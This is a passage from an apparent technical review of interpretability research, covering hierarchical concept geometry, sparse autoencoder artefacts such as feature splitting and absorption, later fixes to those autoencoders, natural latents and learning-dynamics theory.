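An invented category would also pass the comparison with shuffled parents. If we wrongly treat "rube" as the parent of "lant", the cosine is −0.5, far from the 0 for the true parent. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, also regard the contrast with random parents as largely trivial. A wrong parent is nearly orthogonal to the child, so subtracting it creates a large negative dot product whatever the words mean. The test can show whether one category contains another, but not whether the categories are real or invented. A better test is to estimate an "animal" vector from some animal words and check whether it also picks out other animals. A category of toasters and penguins should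 fail this test.

More recent work suggests that language models do contain a real hierarchy, with a simpler origin. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, started from the observation that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. They modelled the strength of this tendency as falling exponentially with the number of steps between two words. For a small tree of organisms, their fitted formula was:

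*f*(*d*) = 1.967 × exp(−1.235*d*)

"Bird" and "fish" are two steps apart, via "animal", which gives about 0.17. "Bird" and "tree" are four steps apart, via "organism", which gives about 0.01. Nava and Wyart proved that vectors built from such a pattern must divide words from coarse to fine. The strongest direction mainly reflects how general a word is. The next strongest separates plants from animals, and weaker ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

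Word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's output vectors both separate broad categories before narrow ones, such as plants from animals before birds from fish. This order held across many parts of WordNet, and the match was clearly better than with shuffled words. Random vectors would fail this test because nothing would make them split broad categories first. The same model also produced steps that were nearly, but not exactly, orthogonal. So the hierarchy is real, but the right angles are not evidence that the network has a special mechanism for it. The hierarchy also depends on which words people use together, so a category that people rarely write about as a group might leave only a faint trace.

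### Hierarchies in the middle layers

Lee and colleagues point out in their survey that Park and colleagues' theory covers only a model's last layer. They argue that a claim about linear representation means little until someone specifies the model, the layer, the data and the exact concept. Their best example of why the exact concept matters is a small network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were right 99% of the time. The network had the information, but divided the pieces differently from the people who first labelled them. Lee and colleagues also note that an earlier study by Park's group found linear directions in Llama 2 for relations such as country and capital, but not for part and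 whole.

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked for hierarchies in the middle layers of four open models. Their data included organisms, places and people's occupations. For each level of a hierarchy, they fitted a linear transformation between an item's representation and its parent's, and used it to find a direction for each parent. They tested these directions on branches they had not used for fitting. For example, they fitted on places in Europe, Oceania and the Americas and tested on places in Asia and Africa.

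In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right parent for 72% of organisms and 89% of people. Sakata and colleagues had already removed every case that the model got wrong in a multiple-choice quiz, so all the remaining errors were on cases the model had answered correctly. For example, the directions placed a dolphin correctly among the cetaceans but then wrongly among the fish. Someone who relied on the directions alone would conclude that the model draws the boundary of "mammal" in the wrong place.

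Sakata and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. In the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France from the representation of "Paris", added the one for Germany, and checked whether the model now preferred "Germany". For organisms, these edits worked 57% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B but only 12% in Qwen3 14B, which was tested on a slightly different set of items, even though the directions identified parent categories well in both models.

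Directions fitted on one kind of hierarchy often identified parents in another, but edits along them mostly stopped working, and for some pairs the edits almost never succeeded. The directions therefore meet the first of Freiesleben's conditions for representing a concept more widely than they meet the second. An overseer could use such a direction to read a category correctly in a new domain, but editing along it might not change what the model does.

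## Why do extracted features come out finer or patchier than human concepts?

A linear probe can find only concepts that a researcher has labelled. To look for concepts without labels, researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite a network's representation as a sum of a few entries, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then name each latent by looking at the inputs that activate it. Many latents resemble human concepts but have odd boundaries. One responds to a capital L but not to a lowercase one, and another responds to most words that start with S but not to "short". Many of these boundaries come from the design of the SAE rather than from the network itself.

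### Superposition

A representation with 768 entries has room for only 768 directions that are all at right angles to each other. Networks seem to represent far more concepts than that by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. Researchers call this superposition. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that superposition relies on each concept being active only in restricted contexts.

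Suppose a toy network has to fit three concepts, A, B and C, into a representation with two entries. It can space their directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only A applies to an input, the representation is (1, 0). Its products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so ignoring negative values leaves only A. If A and B both apply, the representation is the sum of their directions, (0.5, 0.87), and the products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The positive values still identify A and B, but at half strength. If all three apply, the directions cancel out and the representation is (0, 0), the same as if none applied. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts apply at once. Interference is much weaker in larger representations, where even random directions are nearly at right angles.

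Neither entry of the toy representation stands for a single concept. The first, for example, is positive for A and negative for B and C. This mixing of concepts is one reason single units match human labels so loosely.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is meant to recover the separate concepts from the mixture. Its encoder turns a representation *h* into a list of latent activities *z*, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the representation:

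*z* = ReLU(*Eh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

Here *E* and *D* are grids of weights, *b* and *c* are offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *D* is one latent's direction, so *ĥ* is a sum of directions weighted by the latents' activities. An SAE usually has many more latents than *h* has entries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on GPT-2 Small, an early language model whose representations have 768 entries.

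Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two terms:

*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the representation. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the activity of all *m* latents, which favours using few of them, and λ sets its weight. Each latent's direction must have length 1. Otherwise training could double the length of every direction and halve every activity, which would cut the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Top-k SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* most active latents for each input.

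Neither the reconstruction term nor the sparsity term in the training objective rewards a latent for matching a concept that people use. Training will favour a dictionary that matches human concepts less closely if it reconstructs the representation equally well with less activity.

### Splitting

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested SAEs on a concept whose boundary nobody disputes, the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, to name the first letters of words, recorded its representation of each word, and trained a linear probe for each letter. Then they searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for this model, for latents that matched the probes.

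In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, two latents matched the probe for tokens that start with L. One responded to a lowercase l and the other to a capital L. This is feature splitting, in which a larger SAE has several narrower latents where a smaller one has a single latent.

To measure splitting, Chanin and colleagues trained probes that could use only the best latent, the best two, and so on up to 15. They scored each probe by F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

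F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

Suppose half the L-words in a test start with a capital, and one latent detects exactly those words while another detects exactly the rest. Either latent alone has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%, so its F1 is 0.67. Together they have an F1 of 1. In real SAEs, adding a latent raised F1 by less, between 0.05 and 0.1, and the researchers counted any rise above 0.03 as a split. Splitting was more common in SAEs that used fewer latents per input.

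Chanin and colleagues don't consider splitting a serious problem, because both latents are easy to recognise and the distinction between them can be useful. But someone who finds only the capital-L latent could mistake it for the network's whole concept of L.

### Composition

A larger dictionary can also merge concepts that a smaller one keeps apart. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can represent every coloured shape with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. This is sparser, so training favours it if the dictionary has enough latents. Adding three sizes would raise the number of latents needed to nine for the separate concepts and 27 for the combinations.

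The nine-latent dictionary contains no latent for "blue". The network may represent blue as before, but someone who wants to find blue things has to check three latents.

Leask and colleagues tested whether real latents are combinations like these by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The first SAE had 49,152 latents, while the meta-SAE had 2,304 and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that stood for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

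The breakdown is incomplete, because the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. People have a concept of Einstein as well as a concept of scientists, so a latent for Einstein is a problem only if it keeps the latent for scientists from activating on Einstein.

### Absorption

Chanin and colleagues call this kind of gap feature absorption, and it appears because of the L1 penalty. Let *s* be the network's direction for "starts with S" and *t* its direction for the word "short", where both have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The word "short" starts with S, so the network represents it as *s* + *t*.

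An SAE with a separate latent for each direction rebuilds this perfectly with activities of 1 and 1, at an L1 cost of 2. Alternatively, one latent can have the merged direction (*s* + *t*)/√2, which also has length 1. An activity of √2 then rebuilds the representation just as well:

√2 × (*s* + *t*)/√2 = *s* + *t*

The L1 cost is now √2, or about 1.41. But the "starts with S" latent must stay silent on "short", or the reconstruction would include *s* twice. The encoder can arrange this by giving that latent the weights *s* − *t*:

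(*s* − *t*)·*s* = 1

(*s* − *t*)·(*s* + *t*) = 1 − 1 = 0

The latent is therefore active on other words that start with S and silent on "short". Partial absorption saves something too. If the "short" latent takes over a share δ of *s*, the total cost is:

cost = (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This falls from 2 with no absorption to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1, so every step towards full absorption lowers the loss. In their proof, Chanin and colleagues allow the merged direction to be longer than the others, which reduces the value to 1. A top-k SAE has no L1 penalty, but its training similarly favours merging, which frees one of the *k* places for something else.

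The saving causes no errors because the concepts form a hierarchy. "Short" always starts with S, so the merged latent never adds *s* where it doesn't belong. If *t* often appeared without *s*, the merged latent would wrongly add *s* in those cases.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data, where they knew the true features. They created four features with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space and trained an SAE with four latents. One feature was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made one of the rarer features occur only alongside the common one, just as "short" occurs only with an initial S. The latent for the common feature did not activate when the rarer one was present, and the latent for the rarer feature pointed in the merged direction of the two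 features. The other two features were unaffected.

The average L1 penalty on the two related features is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 per input with separate latents, and 0.20 + 0.05 × √2, or about 0.27, with absorption. This 10% reduction was enough to produce the gap.

The gap was less complete in more realistic versions of the experiment. When the common feature varied in strength, its latent still activated alongside the rarer feature, but at 0.22 instead of 1.00. The latent switched off altogether if the common feature was somewhat weaker than usual. When the rarer feature occurred without the common one 5% of the time, the common feature's latent dropped only to 0.67.

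### The "starts with S" latent

The same thing happened in Gemma. One SAE had a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", even though the linear probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Instead, the SAE activated a different latent that responded to variants of the word, such as "SHORT".

This second latent pointed only slightly in the probe's direction, with a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the main latent was on other S-words, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction on "short" as the main latent did on those words.

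To check that the model used this contribution, Chanin and colleagues removed latents one at a time and measured how much less the model favoured the right letter. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. When they took the probe's direction out of that latent and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The network therefore represented the fact that "short" starts with S in the usual direction and used it to answer, so the exclusion of "short" from the concept came only from the SAE's dictionary.

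Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the main latents don't activate at all and one other latent clearly activates in their place.

None of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched the linear probes. The letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in the sparsest SAEs, and low precision and high recall in the least sparse ones. The same network can therefore seem to have too narrow or too broad a concept, depending on the sparsity the researcher chose.

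The derivation also suggests that an SAE gains most by absorbing common cases, because absorption saves 2 − √2, or about 0.59, each time "short" appears. An "animal" latent would then be more likely to miss dogs than aardvarks, whereas people are surest about familiar members of a category. Spot checks that concentrate on unusual animals could easily overlook such gaps.

### Is there a right dictionary size?

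If small dictionaries give broad latents and large ones give narrow or merged latents, a size in between might give the right ones. Leask and colleagues tested this. They call a set of latents canonical if it is unique, complete and made of units that don't break down further.

SAE stitching tests completeness by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent reduces the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice. In that case, the latent can replace the similar ones instead of being added alongside them.

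Latents that improved the reconstruction mostly had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller SAE, so the researchers used 0.7 as the cut-off for a match. In their second-smallest SAE for GPT-2, 657 of the 1,536 latents had no match in the smallest. When one of these, which responded to the phrase "make sure", was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than usual and the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. The researchers could go from 768 latents to 12,288 in stages by adding the new latents and swapping the overlapping ones, and the reconstruction improved on average at each stage.

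Smaller SAEs therefore leave out some features. The meta-SAE results show that larger SAEs contain latents that break down further, often into latents similar to those of a smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a canonical dictionary, and advise researchers to try several sizes and choose whichever suits the task.

This evidence comes from only two language models and no very large SAEs, so some other method might still find a canonical dictionary. But making SAEs larger is unlikely to help, because each additional latent leaves more room for combinations. A researcher who wants to know whether a network groups things as "terrier" or "dog" therefore can't find out by checking which latent an SAE contains.

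### Testing latents against human labels

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares SAE latents for vision models directly with human labels. The researchers used bird photographs from CUB, labelled with 312 attributes such as a striped breast, and everyday scenes from COCO, labelled with 80 kinds of object. They trained four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on CLIP's and DINOv2's representations of whole images.

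For each label, they looked for the best single latent and the best group of up to three, counting a group as active if any of its latents was. They built each group one latent at a time. Suppose 100 photographs show a striped breast, and one latent is active on 50 of them and on no other photographs. Its F1 is 0.67. The next step is to set those 50 aside and find a latent that matches the rest. If that latent is active on 30 of the remaining 50 and has no false positives, the group's F1 rises to 0.89.

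Groups of latents matched the labels better than single latents did in all four types of SAE, as we should expect if SAEs split concepts. In one SAE, the groups for half of the bird attributes had five latents or fewer, although up to 20 were allowed. But on the bird attributes, every SAE still scored well below linear probes trained on the same representations.

A latent can also match a label for the wrong reason. One latent that matched "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes, including a scene with no visible ball. Latents that matched "orange upperparts" also responded to birds with orange underparts, so they seemed to represent the colour but not where it was on the bird.

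To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. Their synCUB dataset has 2,933 pairs in which one attribute of a bird changes, for example from a solid to a spotted breast. In synCOCO, which has 2,534 pairs, one kind of object disappears from the scene. After the breast changes, the latents for "spotted" should switch on and those for "solid" should switch off:

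score = (average change for the added attribute) − (average change for the removed one)

If the "spotted" group switches on in 60% of pairs and the "solid" group switches off in 50%, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1, out of a possible 2. Untrained SAEs scored close to 0.

Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. In top-k SAEs trained on CLIP's representations of birds, the match with the labels improved up to 2,048 latents, while the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. The decline was milder with DINOv2. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes as the best compromise. However, some of the larger SAEs reconstructed the bird representations less accurately, which suggests that they had overfitted a small dataset, so this advice may not apply to SAEs trained on more varied data.

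The edits also switched groups of latents on or off when the attribute matched to the group hadn't changed. This happened about 21% of the time in the bird pairs and 12% in the scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, and faulty edits probably account for some of the changes, but a latent that changes in a fifth of such cases is still an unreliable detector.

### Features with holes in them

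When an SAE processes a vision transformer's patches one by one, its latents can also be literally patchy. A latent for grass may be active on some patches of a lawn while other latents are active on the rest. Pardyl and colleagues noticed similar fragments when they looked for parts in DINOv2's representations.

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) traces the holes to the training loss. The loss computes the reconstruction error and sparsity penalty separately for each patch and then adds them up, so shuffling an image's patches doesn't change the total. The loss therefore doesn't favor a latent that covers a continuous lawn over one that covers scattered pieces of it.

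DINOv2's representations of the patches in an image aren't independent of each other. A patch's neighbours predicted its representation better than the same number of random patches from the same image did. Nearby patches also had more similar representations than distant ones, from the first layer to the last.

The researchers trained SAEs on DINOv2's representations of ADE20K photographs and found the best latent for each labelled class. They then divided that latent's F1 score by that of a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of the entries in DINOv2's representation. The result was 57.5% for a standard top-k SAE, so the best latent for a class was far worse at finding it than the probe.

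### How much of the mismatch belongs to the network?

Comparing a latent with a probe gives a rough estimate of how much of the mismatch with a human concept comes from the latent itself. Suppose the probe for "grass" has an F1 of 0.80 and the best latent reaches 57.5% of that, or 0.46. The latent is then 0.54 short of a perfect match with the human label. The probe is also 0.20 short, which may be due to the network, errors in the labels, or information that no weighted sum can extract. The remaining 0.34 is due to information that the network makes available but the latent doesn't capture.

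Comparing an SAE with a probe can overstate how much of the mismatch with human concepts comes from the SAE. The probe is trained on human labels and the SAE is not, so the probe has an advantage on any concept that people have labelled. The probe may also find a direction that the network never uses. For "short", Chanin and colleagues ruled this out by showing that the model's answer depended on the probe's direction. Nobody has done the same for the bird attributes, where the network itself might represent a striped breast as several things.

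Other evidence also suggests that the extraction tool is responsible. Changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary changes the apparent concepts while the network stays the same. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) points out that SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings, but with different random seeds, can learn substantially different dictionaries. A feature that appears with one seed and not with another is weak evidence about how the network divides things up.

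The gaps in latents therefore seem to come mostly from SAEs, at least for concepts that a linear probe recovers well. It is harder to tell whether the SAE or the network makes latents finer than human concepts. An SAE trained on a network that represents both "dog" and "terrier" could learn a latent for either, so finding only the "terrier" latent doesn't show that the network lacks the broader concept.

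Some odd features do seem to come from the network. Fel and colleagues trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on DINOv2, allowing eight to be active for each patch. The SAE accounted for more than 88% of the variation in the representations. To make the latents' directions more stable across training runs, they required each one to be a weighted average of real representations. They then examined which latents mattered most to simple classifiers trained on DINOv2 for different tasks.

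Classifying objects relied on latents called "elsewhere" detectors, which are active everywhere except on the object. For a rabbit on a lawn, such a latent would be active on the grass but not on the rabbit. It would have zero overlap with the rabbit's outline, so Network Dissection would never label it "rabbit", even though it helps a classifier recognise one. It therefore differs from the human concept in more than being narrower or patchier. Finding the outlines of objects relied on latents for boundaries, and estimating depth relied on three groups of visual cues.

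Fel and colleagues also question whether concepts are directions. They propose that DINOv2 represents a patch by combining several mixtures of typical examples. A patch might be near "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. A concept would then be a bounded region around such examples. Directions are unbounded, so a single latent could mark such a region only roughly, and an SAE might need several latents to cover it. If this is right, some splitting reflects real structure in the network that SAEs describe badly. The evidence so far is indirect. For example, the latents' directions are more clustered than they would be if the network spread its concepts as evenly as possible.

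### Repairing the dictionaries

To reduce holes, Mencattini and colleagues use Spatial-SAE, which divides each patch's latent activities into two sets. It estimates the first set from neighbouring patches and uses the second for whatever this leaves unexplained, such as edges and small objects. The training loss penalises differences between neighbours in the first set. For the top-k version, the best latent's F1 rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of the probe's. This closed about a fifth of the gap to the probe without changing the network, so at least that much of the gap came from the SAE.

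A measure of how consistently latents covered whole regions also rose, from 15.5 to 25.9, but this is less informative because the new loss directly encourages neighbouring patches to share latents. In most versions, Spatial-SAE rebuilt the representations less accurately, especially their fine detail, so a user who cares about small objects might prefer the original.

Another approach, the Matryoshka SAE, targets absorption by arranging latents in nested groups, each of which has to reconstruct the representation without later latents. Suppose the first group contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. If the "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short", the group's squared error is ‖*s* + *t*‖² = 2. If it is active, only *t* is missing and the error is 1. Absorption would now add 1 to the reconstruction error each time "short" appears, while reducing the L1 penalty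 by only 0.59λ. Since λ is normally far below 1, the total loss is lower when the latent stays active.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) goes further by building the hierarchy into the dictionary. It assigns each narrower latent to a broader one and allows the narrower latent to be active only when the broader one is. A "short" latent assigned to "starts with S" could therefore never be active in its place. On GPT-2 Small, both Tree SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs had less splitting and absorption than top-k SAEs with the same number of latents, and far less composition. Tree SAEs also rebuilt representations more accurately than either. Narrower latents assigned to the same broader one were active together less than 3% of the time, so they generally covered different cases. The main drawback is that Tree SAEs contain many latents that are never active.

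Cao and colleagues also found that a latent can be active only where a broader one is without representing a subtype of the broader concept. In one of their SAEs, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" was weakly active on words like "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for political parties looked like a subtype of it. They added a test that requires both latents to point towards the narrower concept, which excluded the political latent. More of the pairs in Tree SAEs passed both tests than in the other SAEs, though some still failed.

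These repairs don't always bring latents closer to human labels. When Klotz and colleagues removed objects from scenes, Matryoshka SAEs trained on CLIP responded less reliably than the other SAE types. Choi and colleagues measured how well the single best latent identified image classes, with 1 as a perfect score. On CLIP, Matryoshka SAEs scored 0.42 and standard SAEs scored 0.48. Preventing gaps in broad latents may not help much if those latents don't match the categories people labelled.

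Choi and colleagues designed their method, ConSDL, to address inconsistency between training runs. An ordinary encoder estimates all the latents' activities in a single step, and these estimates can be poor even when the dictionary is good. In one test on artificial data, the researchers kept an SAE's dictionary fixed and recalculated the activities separately for each input, which raised the correlation with the true activities from 0.83 to 0.98. ConSDL therefore drops the encoder and solves for each input's activities throughout training, which is called sparse coding. It also penalises latents that are active together and point in similar directions.

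The researchers compared runs with different random seeds on four vision and language models, matching each latent with its closest counterpart in another run. The directions of matched latents had an average cosine of 0.84, which is 17.6% above the average for six kinds of SAE. Their activations had a correlation of 0.78, which is 35.9% above the SAE average. Compared with the best SAE on each measure, the gains were 1.9% and 13.3%. The method takes more computation than an SAE, and the researchers tested it only on fairly small models.

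The more reproducible features were often finer than those of ordinary SAEs. A standard SAE had one latent for beer bottles, while ConSDL had five similar ones for things such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. When Choi and colleagues made the dictionary four times larger and allowed more latents per input, six latents for features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies replaced a single "Golden Retriever" latent. Most of these are parts or attributes of a retriever, but a puppy is a kind of dog, so one human category was split in several ways at once.

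Reproducibility makes such features less likely to be accidents of a particular run, but it doesn't show that the network uses them as units. Every run is trained to be sparse, so a distortion that lowers the loss in one run will tend to lower it in the others. The finer features also didn't consistently make human categories easier to find. On CLIP, the single best ConSDL latent identified image classes slightly better than the best latent of any SAE (0.52 against 0.49). On DINOv2, the best five ConSDL latents together did slightly worse than the best five of most SAEs (0.50 against as much as 0.54).

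## Is there reason to expect different learners to reach the same concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that networks with different designs and training data will mostly learn similar concepts. One reason to doubt this is that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network can divide up its activity differently. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) splits the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that is relevant far from the system. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of learners arrive at roughly the same summaries.

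Wentworth argues that the world is abstractable mainly because most details of a system don't help predict anything far from it. A gear contains many moving atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict how the rest of the gearbox moves. When balls bounce in a closed box, any small uncertainty about their positions grows with each collision, until no ball's position can be predicted. But the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so a distant observer, whether human or machine, can learn only those quantities.

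He offers less support for human-compatibility, which he regards as an empirical question. To test it, he proposes simulating a realistic system in detail, computing what information survives at a distance, and checking whether people recognise the result. The tools for doing this did not exist when he wrote. Even if many different learners converge on the same summaries, those might not be summaries that people use.

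### Natural latents

Wentworth and David Lorell later worked out when one learner's concepts must be recoverable from another's. Their central idea is the natural latent, where "latent" means a hidden variable in a learner's model of the world, not an entry in an SAE's dictionary. In Wentworth and Lorell (2025), *Natural Latents*, the variable must meet two conditions. Mediation requires that the parts of a system be independent of each other once the variable is known. Redundancy requires that each part be enough by itself to determine the variable. For systems with many parts, their earlier post *Natural Latents: The Math* uses a weaker form of redundancy, which requires only that the variable still be recoverable when any one part is removed. The two forms are the same when the system has two parts.

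If a coin's bias is unknown and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a first flip of heads raises the chance of heads on the second from 1/2 to 2/3, because the coin probably favours heads. But someone who already knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time learns nothing about the second flip from the first, so the bias satisfies mediation.

Whether the bias satisfies redundancy depends on the number of flips. If two flips give one head and one tail, the share of heads is 50%, but removing either flip changes it to 0% or 100%. Two flips therefore have no natural latent, even approximately. If 2,000 flips give 1,400 heads, removing one flip changes the share by less than 0.04 percentage points, so the bias is approximately a natural latent.

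The exact number of heads does not meet both conditions. Anyone who knows that 1,400 of the 2,000 flips were heads and has seen 1,999 of them can work out the last one, so the flips still depend on each other once the count is known. Only a slightly imprecise estimate of the coin's bias meets both conditions.

### What the theorem guarantees

Two learners can make the same predictions with very different internal models. The post *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives an example in which Alice treats a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob models the same numbers with a large neural network. Wentworth and Lorell asked when Alice can be sure that her concept is a function of whatever variables Bob uses.

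They assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide what they observe into two parts, that they make the same predictions about both, and that the parts are independent given either learner's variables. Bob's variables are then guaranteed to determine Alice's concept if and only if it is a natural latent. This condition is sufficient because Alice can read a natural latent from either part, and Bob's variables must capture everything the two parts have in common. It is necessary because Bob's variable might simply be a complete record of the first part, or of the second, so Alice's concept must be recoverable from each part alone.

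The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell divide 2,000 coin flips into two batches of 1,000 and consider the concept "mostly heads" in the first batch. Before any flips, this is a yes-or-no question with one bit of uncertainty. Someone who has seen only the second batch can nearly always answer it, except when the bias is close to 1/2, and on average has 0.058 bits of uncertainty left. The theorem then limits the uncertainty that remains for anyone who knows Bob's variables:

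remaining uncertainty ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

This limit holds whether Bob's variable is the coin's bias or the state of a huge network, as long as it makes the two batches independent.

The guarantee covers only the information Bob has. If his variable is a complete record of the flips, "mostly heads" is a function of it, but he may never compute that function. A linear probe might also fail to find the concept in his network. The guarantee's assumptions also exclude learners that have different sensors or make worse predictions.

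The theorem also doesn't favour any level of detail. Suppose the two parts are the front and back halves of a terrier, and either half is enough to identify the breed. Bob's variables must then determine whether the thing is a terrier, a dog or an animal. By the same reasoning, they must also determine whether it is "a terrier or a trout", a category nobody uses. Something other than the theorem has to explain why learners would treat "dog" as a single concept.

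In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) wrote formal proofs of several of Wentworth's earlier results and criticised the research programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the field has between one and ten full-time researchers.

### Why networks learn broad distinctions first

One reason to expect particular categories comes from how networks learn. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analysed a network simple enough to solve exactly. It takes an item *x*, such as a canary, and predicts its properties *ŷ* with two layers of weights:

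*ŷ* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*

This is a deep linear network. A single layer could compute the same predictions, but two layers learn them in a different order. The table below uses the four organisms from their example, with a slightly longer list of properties.

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
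| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits such a table into separate patterns, each with a strength *s*, its singular value. Here the strengths follow from counting shared properties. The canary has three properties, shares two with the salmon, and shares one each with the oak and the rose. Adding the counts for items on the same side of a distinction and subtracting those for items on the other side gives *s*²:

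what all four share: *s*² = 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, so *s* ≈ 2.65

animals against plants: *s*² = 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, so *s* ≈ 1.73

canary against salmon: *s*² = 3 − 2 = 1, so *s* = 1

The distinction between oak and rose also has a strength of 1. Saxe and colleagues proved that if the weights start out small, the network learns each pattern in a time of about:

*t* ≈ (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε)

τ sets the overall pace of learning and ε is the pattern's initial strength. With ε = 0.001, the network learns what all four organisms share by about 3.0τ, the difference between animals and plants by 4.3τ, and the difference between canary and salmon by 6.9τ. For a single-layer network, the formula has no division by *s* and the three times are 7.9τ, 7.5τ and 6.9τ, so the network does not learn the broad distinctions first.

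Partway through training, the deep network overgeneralises. At 3τ, it has learned 95% of the distinction between animals and plants but only 29% of the distinction between canary and salmon. Its prediction for "salmon flies" is then about 0.34, although no training example supports this. The prediction later falls back to 0. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to those of children who believe that worms have bones.

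The order in which a network learns distinctions depends on what it has to predict. If it had to produce only each item's name, no two items would share a property, so all the singular values would be equal and the network would not learn broad distinctions first. This may partly explain why vision models trained on labels group things so poorly at the level of "animal".

The theory also predicts which categories a network won't learn at all. For a category hidden among unrelated items and features, Saxe and colleagues define its coherence as:

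*C* = *r* × (items in the category × features they share) / √(all items × all features)

Here *r* measures how much more often members have those features than other things do. The network learns nothing about the category unless *C* is above 1. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and *r* = 1, a category of 40 items that share 40 features has a coherence of 1,600/1,265, or about 1.26, so the network can learn it. If the 40 items share only ten features, *C* is about 0.32 and the network can't. Coherence therefore separates "dog" from "terrier or trout", which the theorem about natural latents does not do.

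This account doesn't fully match how people sort things. In a plain hierarchy like the one above, the broadest category always has the advantage, whereas adults usually name things at the basic level. Saxe and colleagues get a basic-level advantage only by assuming that members of different basic categories are actively dissimilar, rather than just having less in common.

Networks can learn different representations even from identical training. Saxe and colleagues showed that two of their networks must represent the same items as similar if both solve the task with the smallest possible weights. Networks trained from small random weights come close to this minimum. Two networks that started from large random weights learned to make the same predictions but represented different items as similar.

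### Do trained networks converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that real networks converge. It proposes that as networks improve, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, whatever data they learn from. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also had representations that were more similar to one another.

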